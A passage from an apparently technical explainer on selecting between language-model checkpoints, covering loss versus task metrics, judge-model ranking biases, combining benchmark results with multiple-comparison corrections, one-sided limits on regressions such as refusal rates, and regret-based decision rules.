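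*TrialJev* (2026), which trains models to judge whether patients qualify for medical trials, selected checkpoints by lowest loss and kept some that had learned almost nothing. In runs with a 0.8-billion-weight model, the lowest loss came at steps 100 to 1,000, where it was between 0.67 and 0.72. Giving every yes-or-no question even odds would produce a loss of 0.69. Accuracy later climbed to 65 to 67 percent in some of those runs. The loss was also noisy. The validation data came from only 15 patients, and in one run of a 9-billion-weight model the loss jumped between 0.54 and 1.04 from checkpoint to checkpoint.

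The second cause is that reading a reference answer is a different task from writing one. During the loss calculation, the checkpoint is always given the correct words so far. When it writes its own answer, it continues from its own words, including any mistakes. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) gives this mismatch as a reason why a low loss doesn't guarantee good output. Most problems also have more than one good answer, and the loss rises if a checkpoint shifts probability from the reference to a different correct solution.

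For agents, which must act on their own earlier steps, the checkpoint with the lowest loss often isn't the one with the best task score. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, 10 of 11 question-answering runs had their lowest loss after the first pass through the training data, but the best task score always came after the third pass or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered the score by 2.1 to 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9, though the winner's curse makes these figures a little too high. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), runs on three versions of the training data all reached their lowest loss near step 600. With two of those versions, accuracy on four benchmarks was highest at step 1,396, although the researchers tested only four checkpoints from each run.

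Replacing the loss with another precise metric doesn't necessarily help. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, examined ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for teaching computer science in Chinese. One of their metrics, character F1, measures how many characters an answer shares with a reference. The version with the highest character F1 on a set of difficult topics did worst on 1,359 multiple-choice exam questions, 3.75 points below the original model. Its training had made its writing more like the textbook's but had erased some of its knowledge of the subject.

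Calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, can fail even more badly. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) used it to choose among checkpoints of image classifiers. In 94.4 percent of runs on one dataset, this selected the checkpoint from step 0, before any training on the task. Those checkpoints were right only 2.55 percent of the time, but their calibration error was low because their confidence was also low. To avoid this, the researchers compared calibration only among checkpoints whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best. That is a sensible way to use a second metric in a near tie, provided that users care about what it measures.

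### When loss works

The best evidence for using loss comes from O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on data from four business customers, using many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and had a judge model grade the results. When the model, data and fine-tuning method were the same, runs with lower loss tended to get higher grades. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that ranking runs by loss gave exactly the same order as ranking them by grade. Loss was a poor guide for comparing model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than similarly sized Qwen models on some of the tasks but got lower grades.

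This doesn't contradict the results of Chang and colleagues, because O'Neill and colleagues compared the ends of separate runs, some of which had poorly chosen learning rates. Badly tuned runs tend to have both a high loss and poor answers, which produces a strong correlation between loss and answer quality. On two of the customers' tasks, the eight fully fine-tuned Qwen runs had similar losses, which is the situation most like a near tie, and the correlation there was close to zero, at +0.13. The training data also made loss a better predictor of the grades, because O'Neill and colleagues had revised every example until it passed the same judge that later graded the models. A low loss therefore meant staying close to answers the judge had already approved.

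In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of metric on simpler networks that classify images or table rows. For each run, they compared the chosen checkpoint's test score with the best test score of any checkpoint in that run. The next table covers networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss. It gives the accuracy shortfall that the worst 5 percent of runs exceeded, as a percentage of the best score. C-Loss is an alternative loss that limits how much any one confident mistake can add to the total.

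| Data and procedure | Chosen by standard loss | Chosen by C-Loss | Chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, all checkpoints available | 18.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Tables, all checkpoints available | 12.5 | 19.3 | 10.4 |
| Images, early stopping | 18.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Tables, early stopping | 17.1 | 16.3 | 19.8 |

The image results fit the overconfidence explanation, since limiting the penalty for confident mistakes removed nearly all of the damage. But the table results don't fit it, because C-Loss did worse there than the standard loss when all checkpoints were available.

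Early stopping, which in this study ended training after 20 passes without improvement, also changed the order. Accuracy can stay flat before rising again, so a rule based on accuracy may stop training too soon. Chang and colleagues cite this study, under an earlier title, as evidence for choosing by loss. But in its current version, once training was complete, the smallest shortfall most often came from choosing by the metric that matters to the user. None of the networks were language models, so the study is a weak guide to choosing between A and B.

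Developers can check a metric on their earlier runs by using it to choose checkpoints, then scoring them on separate questions of the kind they care about. In *AdaTutor* (2026), simulated lessons with a tutoring model reached 88.55 percent accuracy using the lowest-loss checkpoint and 91.92 percent using the checkpoint chosen by running full lessons. That comparison used the same validation lessons to choose and to score, so part of the 3.4-point gap may be luck.

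### Ranking checkpoints with a judge model

Many tasks have no single correct answer to compare with. Developers then often ask another language model to judge the answers. In *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, Xu and colleagues propose a way to do this for late checkpoints of a model that answers questions about images:

1. The judge scores each answer separately, using written criteria such as accuracy and support from the image. Checkpoints with clearly low averages drop out.
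2. For each question, the judge sees the answers of four to six remaining checkpoints together and ranks them. Each rank earns points, and the points are averaged over all questions.
3. The judge compares the closest candidates two at a time.
4. People check a small number of cases in which the ranking is still uncertain.

Scoring each answer separately works poorly near a tie because good answers all get similar scores. In one of the paper's examples, two answers scored 0.94 and 0.91 because both correctly named the subject of the picture. Comparing the answers side by side, the judge could prefer the one with more useful detail.

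The team used about 2,400 questions, many of them about text in photographs. They repeatedly drew subsets of 500 to 800 questions and checked whether the ranking stayed the same.

| Method | Consistency of the top choice | Probability that one checkpoint beats another |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Joint ranking | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Removing images whose text people couldn't read also cut the share of pairs that changed order between subsets, from 32.5 to 11.2 percent. Nobody can tell whether an answer about illegible text is right, so judgments of such answers are mostly noise. However, the resulting ranking applies only to readable images, and users may well upload blurred ones.

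The team also tried replacing the average score with

median − *β* × (median − 20th percentile) + *γ* × (80th percentile − median),

which lowers a checkpoint's score if its worst answers are far below its typical ones. This raised the stability of the ranking from 0.76 to 0.85. It also changes the question from which checkpoint is best on average to which one is good without failing badly, and developers should prefer it only if that is what they want to know.

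### A stable ranking can still be wrong

The consistency figures are hard to interpret because every subset comes from the same 2,400 questions, so a lucky lead on the full set carries over into the subsets, as it does with bootstrap resamples. If two checkpoints were equally good, the lucky leader would on average win about 65 percent of random subsets of 500 questions and 70 percent of subsets of 800. The 0.61 for separate scores is therefore no evidence of a real difference. For a single pair, a figure of 0.92 would require a lead of 2.0 to 2.7 standard errors on the full set, which is better evidence but does not mean 92 percent certainty.

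Other results from the same study suggest that some of the rankings are unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions. In joint ranking, the step 2,000 checkpoint beat the step 8,000 checkpoint on 63 percent of questions and the step 12,000 checkpoint on 69 percent. With 2,400 questions, even 60 percent would be about ten standard errors from an even split.

But a judge with a constant bias would produce equally stable results. If it always preferred the longer answer, and one checkpoint wrote longer answers than the rest, that checkpoint would come first in every subset. Joint ranking might separate the candidates more clearly because it makes differences in quality easier to notice, or because it does the same for differences in length or style. To find out which, the developers would have to compare the judge's choices with those made by people who hadn't seen the judge's. Xu and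 colleagues conclude that their full procedure agrees best with human judgment, but they don't give the rate of agreement in any of their tables.

### Position and length bias

Judges often favour an answer because of where it appears. Zhang and Fan measured this by showing each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often the verdict changed. It changed in 11.8 percent of cases when one version of their model was clearly better, and in as many as 21.5 percent when the versions were closely matched. This would be expected if the judge slightly favours one position, because that preference decides the verdict only when the answers are about equally good.

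If A's answer always came first, this bias could make A the winner. Using both orders removes the systematic advantage, but the comparisons in which the verdict changes no longer help to separate the candidates. For a true win share of 50 + 100*Δ* percent among the remaining comparisons, Zhang and Fan calculate that 80 percent power requires about

*n* = 1/(1 − *η*) × [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(0.25 − *Δ*²))/*Δ*]²

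prompts, where *η* is the share of comparisons with no clear verdict. With a fifth of comparisons undecided, detecting a 55 percent win share takes 983 prompts. Their own benchmark had 144, enough to detect a win share of about 63 percent reliably.

The team had used those 144 prompts to decide whether to replace the current version. The judge gave each version 61 wins, and the team kept the old one. On the 1,359 exam questions, the rejected version later scored 70.79 percent and the old one 67.92 percent. The rejected version correctly answered 124 questions that the old one missed, and missed 85 that the old one got right (p = 0.0084). Zhang and Fan conclude that the rejected version was better at the exam and no worse at open-ended answers.

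Both parts of that conclusion need some caution. The exam comparison was one of nine with the version in use, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0056. Winning 61 out of 122 is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 41 to 59 percent, so the judge's results don't show that the two versions were equally good at open-ended answers.

Length bias is harder to remove, because swapping the order of two answers doesn't change how long they are. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good, but in one comparison out of ten the judge simply picks the longer answer. If B's answers are always longer, B will win 55 percent of the time. An evaluation large enough to detect a real 55 percent win share would be just as likely to detect this one, which comes only from length.

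Xu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges favour long answers. In their own example, a judge preferred richer detail, which could be because the answer was more useful or because it was longer. But judges don't always reward length. When one of Zhang and Fan's versions began writing answers about 16 percent longer on general questions, its average grade from the judge fell from 3.70 to 3.48 out of 5, while its character F1 rose. Developers can check for this bias by counting only pairs of answers with similar lengths and seeing whether B still wins.

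### Judging only the answers that differ

Judging costs money, so developers may not be able to afford the thousand or more prompts that a close comparison needs. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, point out that some judgments are unnecessary. If checkpoints A and B give word-for-word the same answer to a prompt, a judge that scores each answer separately would give both the same score. The difference is zero whatever the score is, so those answers don't need to be judged.

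Checkpoints that write long answers with some randomness rarely produce identical text, even if they are nearly the same model. The method therefore links their random choices:

1. Draw an answer from A.
2. Calculate the probability that each checkpoint would write exactly that answer. If B's probability is at least as high as A's, use the same answer for B. If it is lower, use it with a probability equal to B's divided by A's.
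3. Otherwise, draw B's answer from those that B is more likely to give than A is.

Linking how the two checkpoints' answers are sampled makes them agree as often as possible without changing how often each checkpoint gives any answer. Suppose A answers "yes" 70 percent of the time and B 68 percent, and both otherwise answer "no". Their answers would differ 43 percent of the time if sampled independently, but only 2 percent if linked. Linking therefore reduces both the answer-sampling noise in the difference between the checkpoints and the number of judgments needed.

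For two models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion weights, each compared with slightly modified versions of itself, the method avoided 55.8 and 90.1 percent, respectively, of the judgments that remained after removing repeats. With independent answers, it avoided almost none. In three reinforcement learning runs, it matched the precision of independent sampling at 46 to 51 percent lower cost, including the cost of generating the answers. Zhang and colleagues chose the precision target after the runs. The target covers only noise from sampling answers, not the uncertainty from the choice of those 128 prompts.

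The method is most promising for checkpoints that are close together in training, because the share of judgments it avoids depends on how similar they are. It avoided 60 to 80 percent of judgments when comparing the starting model with step 10 of reinforcement learning, but only 4 to 5 percent between steps 50 and 250. It requires access to both checkpoints' exact probabilities and works only with judges that score one answer at a time, so it can't reduce the judging needed for the joint rankings or pairwise comparisons of Xu and colleagues. It also reproduces the judge's full set of scores exactly, so any preference the judge has for long answers remains.

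## What if the benchmarks disagree about which checkpoint is better?

Suppose developers test A and B on five more benchmarks, and the two checkpoints disagree on 9 percent of the questions in each. The p-values come from the mid-p version of the paired test described earlier.

| Benchmark | Questions | Only A right | Only B right | A minus B (points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
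| Exam questions | 10,000 | 430 | 470 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Reading | 3,600 | 153 | 171 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics | 2,500 | 124 | 101 | +0.9 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Instruction following | 900 | 31 | 50 | −2.1 | 1.0 | 0.035 |
| Coding | 100 | 7 | 2 | +5.0 | 3.0 | 0.11 |

A leads on two benchmarks and B on three.

### One small benchmark can dominate the average

The usual way to settle this is to average the differences. If the benchmarks have weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and their paired differences have standard errors *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, then

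standard error of the weighted average = √(*w*₁²*s*₁² + *w*₂²*s*₂² + …).

The variances add because the benchmarks contain different questions, so luck on one is unrelated to luck on another.

With equal weights, A leads by 0.6 points, and the standard error is √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.6² + 1.0² + 3.0²)/5 = √10.7/5, or 0.65 points. Coding, which has 100 questions, contributes 9.0 of the 10.7 under the square root, or 84 percent of the variance. Without coding, B leads by 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.33. B would also lead with coding included if two of A's seven coding wins had gone to B.

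The formula also shows where more questions would help. Adding 300 coding questions would lower the standard error of the average from 0.65 to 0.40 points, while adding 30,000 exam questions would leave it at 0.65.

### Weighting by importance or by precision

The developers could instead give each benchmark a weight proportional to 1/*s*², which produces the smallest possible standard error. Exam questions then get 58 percent of the weight and coding 0.6 percent, and B leads by 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.23. Because the discordance rate is the same on every benchmark, this weighting is equivalent to pooling all 17,100 questions into one test.

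Precision weights give the best estimate of the difference between A and B if that difference is the same on every benchmark. If it isn't, the result mostly reflects the exam questions, because there are so many of them. Importance weights reflect the work that users will bring, which is usually what a developer choosing a checkpoint cares about. If 40 percent of that work is coding, coding should get 40 percent of the weight. This raises the standard error to at least 1.2 points, but a bigger coding benchmark would lower it.

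Wang warns that plainly averaging a large benchmark such as MMLU with a small one such as HumanEval probably gives a worse result than MMLU alone. That is true if both are supposed to measure the same general ability, but MMLU alone says little about programming. Wang's suggestion is to divide each difference by its standard error and combine the resulting *z*-scores:

combined *z* = (*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …)/√(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …).

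With equal weights, this gives −0.55 for A versus B, which very slightly favors B. A small benchmark can't dominate the sum just because it is noisy. The drawback is that the result measures strength of evidence, so a trivial difference on a huge benchmark can count as much as a large difference on a small one.

An invented example from Miller shows how the weights can change which model comes out ahead. A model called Galleon beats another called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH (standard error 0.7), but loses by 3.1 on HumanEval (2.1) and by 2.7 on MGSM (1.7). Miller argues that a careful analyst would still lean towards Galleon, because only the MATH result is statistically significant. Precision weights put Galleon ahead by 1.3 points (standard error 0.6), but equal weights put Dreadnought ahead by 1.1 (0.9). The data establish that Galleon is better on MATH, but not which model is better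 for someone who cares equally about all three benchmarks.

### Counting wins

If two checkpoints had equal true scores on 20 benchmarks, about one of the 20 differences would have a p-value below 0.05, and the chance of at least one would be 64 percent. A single significant win among many benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that one checkpoint is better.

The sign test counts every win, significant or not, and treats each benchmark as a coin toss. According to *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006), a model needs to win at least 15 of 20 benchmarks for a p-value below 0.05. The test is weak because it ignores the size of each win.

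Counting only the significant wins can miss a consistent difference. Some researchers do this because the other wins could be luck, but Demšar imagines one algorithm beating another on all of 1,000 data sets, never significantly. The count of significant wins would be zero to zero, yet luck could hardly explain all 1,000 wins, even if it could explain any one of them.

To claim a difference on a particular benchmark, developers need to allow for having looked at all of them. Holm's correction does this with less loss of power than the Bonferroni correction:

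1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*. If it is lower, that difference is significant.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), the one after with 0.05/(*m* − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails. That difference and all the remaining ones are not significant.

The smallest p-value for A and B is 0.035, on instruction following. That is above 0.05/5 = 0.01, so the procedure stops at once, and the developers can't claim a difference on any of the five benchmarks.

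Holm's correction can find a significant difference that Bonferroni's misses. In one example, Demšar compares a standard decision-tree program with three tuned versions and gets p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Under Holm's correction, the first is below its threshold of 0.05/3 = 0.017 and the second is below its threshold of 0.05/2 = 0.025, so both of those versions differ significantly from the standard program. Bonferroni's correction uses 0.017 for all three, so the second difference would not be significant.

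Holm's correction also works when the tests are related. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, relies on this because its four benchmarks all test the same trained models. Its gain of 8.28 points on MATH500 was still significant after the correction (p < 0.001).

The correction is valid only if it covers every comparison the developers made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore applies it to all pairs of models, including those a user might not report. The library also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false claims among all claims. That method is more lenient, but Demšar considers it less suitable here because researchers must first decide what share of false claims they will accept.

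### Treating each benchmark as one observation

Demšar objects to averaging scores over data sets, because a point on one may not mean the same as a point on another, and one extreme result can outweigh all the rest. He recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats each data set as a single observation. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks for each side. For A and B, the differences from smallest to largest are −0.4, −0.5, +0.9, −2.1 and +5.0. A gets ranks 3 and 5, for a total of 8, and B gets 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 7, which is the most even split possible with five benchmarks.

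This test needs more benchmarks than many developers have. Even if A had won all five, the two-sided p-value would have been 2/32, or 0.0625, with either this test or the sign test. (Demšar's table for the sign test lists five wins out of five as significant, but it appears to use a normal approximation.) This test also assumes that each result is reliable. Coding gets the top rank in the example largely because it is the noisiest benchmark, and noisy benchmarks tend to produce the biggest differences.

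Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, propose a hierarchical Bayesian model that accounts for this noise. It assumes that the true differences on the various data sets come from one distribution, with an unknown average and spread, and that each observed difference is the true one plus noise, whose size varies by data set. Fitting all the data sets together shrinks the noisiest differences most. If the true differences between A and B are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the coding lead shrinks from 5.0 points to 0.5, and the instruction-following deficit from 2.1 to 1.1. The equally weighted average of the corrected differences then favours B by 0.1 points. But five benchmarks are too few to estimate the spread well, so the answer depends heavily on the prior.

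The method also uses a practical margin, and gives the probabilities that one model is better by more than the margin, that the other is, and that the two are practically equivalent. Benavoli and colleagues compared five older classification programs on 54 data sets with a 1-point margin. For two nearly identical decision-tree programs, the Wilcoxon test gave a p-value below 0.001, but the Bayesian analysis gave a probability of almost 1 that they were practically equivalent. In another comparison, a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test gave a 91 percent probability that one program was better by more than the margin. The hierarchical model, which also used the noise within each data set, reduced that probability to 46 percent and gave a 51 percent probability that the programs were practically equivalent.

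They also reject corrections such as Holm's, because two analysts with the same data can reach different conclusions if one planned four comparisons and the other ten. They think shrinkage and the practical margin already guard against false alarms. That protection depends on the model's assumptions, whereas Holm's guarantee requires only valid p-values.

Both the Wilcoxon test and the hierarchical model treat the benchmarks as independent draws from a larger collection of tasks, but real benchmark suites overlap. If ten out of 20 benchmarks test mathematics, a checkpoint that is slightly better at mathematics may win all ten, and both methods will count this as ten independent pieces of evidence. If the true differences on 20 benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average is about as informative as that of three independent benchmarks, since 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3.

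### Noise or a real trade-off

The benchmarks may also disagree because A is better at some things and B at others. You can check this quickly with Cochran's Q, a test that medical researchers use when combining trials. For each benchmark, take the difference between A and B, subtract the precision-weighted average difference, divide by the standard error and square the result. Q is the sum of these squares. If the true difference were the same on all five benchmarks, Q would average 4. Here it is 10.8, which gives a p-value of 0.03. This is some evidence that the difference varies, even though neither checkpoint is clearly better on any particular benchmark after Holm's correction.

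The developers need new questions to find out more, because the winner's curse also inflates gaps chosen for their size. Suppose they test both checkpoints on 2,500 new questions of each kind. A leads by 2.4 points on coding and B leads by 1.8 on instruction following, each with a standard error of 0.6. Both differences remain significant after Holm's correction, so the trade-off is real.

More data can't make this disagreement go away. If coding has weight *w* and instruction following has weight 1 − *w*, A's overall lead is 2.4*w* − 1.8(1 − *w*), which is zero when *w* is 43 percent. Allowing for noise, A is clearly better for users who give coding more than about 64 percent of the weight, and B is clearly better for those who give it less than about 20 percent. Between those values, the data are too noisy to show which is better. Developers should choose the weights before they see these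 results, because otherwise they can pick weights that favour the checkpoint they already like.

Further training can cause trade-offs like this by improving one skill while weakening another, as happened with textbook style and exam scores in Zhang and Fan's teaching model.

### Limits that no average may override

Some losses are unacceptable however large the gains elsewhere. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, applies this principle to benchmarks of abilities that could be misused, where lower scores are safer. Developers may treat a new model as no riskier than one already judged safe only if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on any relevant capability benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. A lower score on one benchmark can't make up for a higher score on another. The code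 also calls for a wide safety margin for measurement error.

An average over benchmarks can hide a loss on one of them. Kübler and colleagues therefore include a "max drop" test, which compares the largest loss on any one benchmark, measured in standard errors, with the largest loss in simulations where neither model is better. When they stored the weights of the 8-billion-weight Llama model in 8 bits, the loss over all the questions pooled together was only 0.11 points (p = 0.21), but the max drop test gave a p-value of 0.014. This was one of ten variants of that model, so the result could be a false alarm, but developers can use it to pick which benchmark to examine.

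Checking for a statistically significant loss is still a poor way to enforce a limit. Suppose a new checkpoint's refusal rate on harmful requests may be at most 1 percentage point lower than the current one's. The developers try 200 requests, and the two checkpoints differ on 4 percent of them. If the new checkpoint's true rate is 2 points lower, twice the permitted loss, a one-sided test will fail to find a significant loss about six times in ten. With fewer requests it would fail more often, so a rule that blocks only significant losses makes it easier for developers to get a worse checkpoint approved by testing less.

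The safer rule is to make the new checkpoint show that it meets the limit, using one side of the equivalence test. It passes only if its observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below 1 point. A checkpoint whose true loss is exactly 1 point then passes only 5 percent of the time. With 200 requests, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the new checkpoint would have to beat the current one by more than 1.3 points to pass. For an equally safe checkpoint to pass 80 percent of the time, the developers need about

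*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.04/0.01² ≈ 2,500 requests.

Stricter limits quickly increase the number of questions needed. By the power formula of Kübler and colleagues, detecting a loss of 0.2 points with 95 percent probability takes about 240,000 questions at 9 percent discordance and 110,000 at 4.2 percent.

When there are several limits, the new checkpoint has to pass every test, so the developers don't need Holm's correction to keep bad checkpoints out. But good checkpoints are more likely to fail. If an equally good checkpoint has an 80 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33 percent chance of passing all five. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 1.8 times as many questions in each test.

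## Which checkpoint should be kept when the difference stays unresolved?

Suppose checkpoints A and B both meet every fixed limit, and the developers have no more test questions. A is still 1.2 points ahead, with a standard error of 0.96. That isn't enough to claim that A is better, but the developers have to keep one.

### What a wrong choice costs

Expected regret, as before, is the true gap *δ* times the probability of keeping the worse checkpoint. Developers who always take the higher scorer make that mistake only when noise favours the worse checkpoint by more than *δ*. If the paired difference has standard error *s*, then

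expected regret = *δ* × Φ(−*δ*/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

The expected regret, which is the gap multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly, is small for both tiny and large gaps. It peaks when the gap is 0.75 standard errors. The developers then choose wrongly 23 percent of the time, and the expected regret is 0.17 standard errors, or 0.16 points for A and B. Taking the higher scorer loses no more than this on average, whatever the true scores are. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) proves that no other rule has a smaller worst-case expected regret if the noise follows a bell curve.

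Opocher's (2026) review of decision rules in economics, *Producing Policy Recommendations*, points out that such a guarantee describes a procedure's average performance over many samples, so it doesn't give the likely loss for one particular set of results. Estimating that loss requires a prior. If true differences between checkpoints have a standard deviation of half a point, the prior used in the earlier illustration, the expected loss is 0.08 points from keeping A and 0.33 points from keeping B.

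Many developers instead keep the current checkpoint unless a new one beats it with a p-value below 0.05. If B is the current checkpoint and the test is one-sided, this rule rarely replaces B by mistake, but it often keeps B when A is better. Its worst-case regret is 0.84 standard errors, or 0.80 points, about five times that of choosing the checkpoint with the higher score.

The two rules also need very different amounts of data. In *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, Manski and Tetenov (2015) considered trials that compare two treatments in separate groups of patients, where treatment either succeeds or fails for each patient. They calculated how many patients each group needs to keep the average loss below a chosen limit, whatever the true success rates are.

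| Largest average loss allowed (points) | Take the higher scorer | Switch only if p < 0.05 | Switch only if p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
| 3 | 17 | 382 | 879 |
| 5 | 6 | 138 | 310 |
| 10 | 2 | 33 | 79 |

A conventional trial with 80 percent power to detect a 1-point difference would need 30,912 patients in each group.

A benchmark that is far too small to prove which checkpoint is better can still be large enough for choosing one. For checkpoints that answer the same questions, setting 0.17 × √(*d*/*n*) equal to the allowed loss *ε* gives *n* ≈ 0.029 × *d*/*ε*². A and B have a discordance of 9.2 percent, so 2,700 questions keep the average loss below 0.1 points. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 points with 80 percent power would take about 720,000 questions.

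### When a stricter rule makes sense

In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) objects to choosing treatments by significance tests. Researchers conventionally accept a 5 percent chance of adopting an inferior treatment and a 10 to 20 percent chance of rejecting a superior one. He sees no justification for that imbalance, and the convention ignores how much patients lose from each mistake.

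*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an invented example in which patients with a certain cancer live for one year on average with the usual treatment and would live for either four months or five years with a new one. Suppose a test has a 5 percent chance of choosing the new treatment when it is worse and a 20 percent chance of rejecting it when it is better. The average loss is then 0.03 years if the new treatment is worse and 0.8 years if it is better. Swapping the two error rates would change these losses to 0.13 and 0.2 years.

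The imbalance can be reasonable when a mistaken switch does more harm than a missed one. Opocher describes a 2012 method by the economist Tetenov in which the decision-maker counts each point lost through a mistaken switch *K* times as heavily as a point lost by failing to switch. The decision-maker then sets the threshold for switching so that the two weighted worst cases are equal. The last column of the table applies this method to the choice of whether to replace B with A.

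| Weight on a mistaken switch (*K*) | Lead needed (standard errors) | Lead needed by A (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| 31 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 102 | 1.645 | 1.6 |

Developers who require the one-sided 5 percent test, shown in the last row, are acting as if a mistaken switch deserved about 100 times the weight of a missed improvement. For a 1 percent test, the weight is about 970. A's actual lead is enough for anyone whose weight is below about 31.

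If replacing B means retesting products or rewriting prompts, the developers can estimate how many points of improvement would justify that work and switch only if the expected gain is larger. Under the half-point prior, the expected gain from replacing B with A is 0.26 points, so even a modest amount of work could justify keeping B.

The strongest objection to taking the higher scorer is that the regret formula covers only what the benchmark measures. Manski and Tetenov extend their analysis to trials that leave out part of the population. If a fraction *κ* of patients come from a group the trial never sampled, the worst-case regret can rise by *κ* times the full range of outcomes. For a benchmark that leaves out 5 percent of what users ask for, that is 5 points, because the data can't rule out that the chosen checkpoint fails all those requests and the other handles them all. Checkpoints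 from one run are unlikely to differ that much. But an untested weakness can easily do more than 0.16 points of harm, so a checkpoint with a long record of safe use has an advantage that the benchmark doesn't measure.

A public claim that A is better than B should also meet the stricter standard, because readers will take it as a statement about the true scores.

Developers who can still get more questions have a third option, which is to collect more data before choosing. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, propose deciding at once if the observed difference is enough standard errors from zero, and otherwise paying for a follow-up. The threshold falls as the follow-up gets more expensive. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is right only if a follow-up as precise as the original study costs about 0.15 percent of a standard error.

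In the example, that is 0.0014 points. If one extra point of accuracy is worth $100,000 to the developers, a threshold of 1.96 makes sense only if 1,000 more questions cost about $140. If the questions cost more, the developers should accept weaker evidence, and if they can't test further, they should keep the checkpoint with the higher score.

### Naming a set of candidates

With more than two checkpoints, the developers may want to know which ones are still plausible as the best. Suppose five checkpoints answer the same 1,000 questions and score as follows:

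| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.2 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |

Suppose also that every pair of checkpoints disagrees on 9.2 percent of the questions. The standard error of each difference is then 0.96 points, and the unshared noise in each score is 0.96/√2, or 0.68 points.

In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed a way to plan such a comparison. The developers choose the smallest gap that matters to them, such as 1 point, and a probability, such as 95 percent. They then use enough questions that, if the best checkpoint is at least that much better than the next, it will get the top score with at least that probability. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller gaps, which fall in what Bechhofer called the indifference zone. For five candidates and 95 percent, the gap has to be at least 3.06 times the unshared noise, so a 1-point gap takes about 4,300 questions. With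 1,000 questions, the guarantee covers gaps of 2.1 points or more.

The top scorer can be more than 2.1 points worse than the best checkpoint only if noise has shifted the difference between their scores by more than 2.1 points. By the same calculation, the probability of this happening with any of the four other checkpoints is at most 5 percent, so the developers can be 95 percent confident that A is within 2.1 points of the best.

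Shanti Gupta's subset selection fixes the number of questions and lets the number of checkpoints kept vary. Using the same multiplier of 3.06, the developers keep every checkpoint that scores within 2.1 points of the highest, which leaves A, B and C. The set has at least a 95 percent probability of containing the best checkpoint, whatever the true scores are.

The model confidence set, which the economists Hansen, Lunde and Nason published in 2011, removes candidates one at a time:

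1. Find the checkpoint whose score is furthest below the average of the remaining group, measured in standard errors.
2. Test whether chance could explain that distance if all of them had the same true score.
3. If not, drop that checkpoint and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The five scores average 69.5, and E is 1.7 points below that. If all five checkpoints were equally good, the lowest score would be more than 1.4 points below the average in only 5 percent of evaluations, so the procedure removes E. The other four average 69.9. D is 1.0 points below that, which is within the limit of 1.3 for four checkpoints, so the procedure stops with A, B, C and D. It keeps D because it measures D's distance from the group average, whereas Gupta's rule measures it from A's score. In practice, the limits come from a paired bootstrap, so the method doesn't require every pair of checkpoints to disagree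 equally often.

Being in the set doesn't show that a checkpoint is as good as A. A tiny benchmark would leave all five in the set because it can't distinguish them. If the developers have no other information about the checkpoints in the set, A is still the natural choice. Choosing among five carries more regret than choosing between two. If one checkpoint is better than four equally good rivals, taking the top scorer loses up to 0.36 points on average.

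### Spending further questions on the close contenders

If the developers can afford more questions, it is wasteful to keep testing E. Successive elimination is a standard method from the study of best-arm identification, the problem of finding the best of several options from noisy trials. It works like this:

1. Shuffle the questions, divide them into batches, and fix the number of batches in advance.
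2. Give the first batch to every candidate.
3. Drop any candidate that is clearly behind the leader.
4. Give the next batch to the survivors and compare them on all the questions so far.
5. Stop when one candidate remains, the questions run out, or the possible loss from keeping the leader is below the practical margin.

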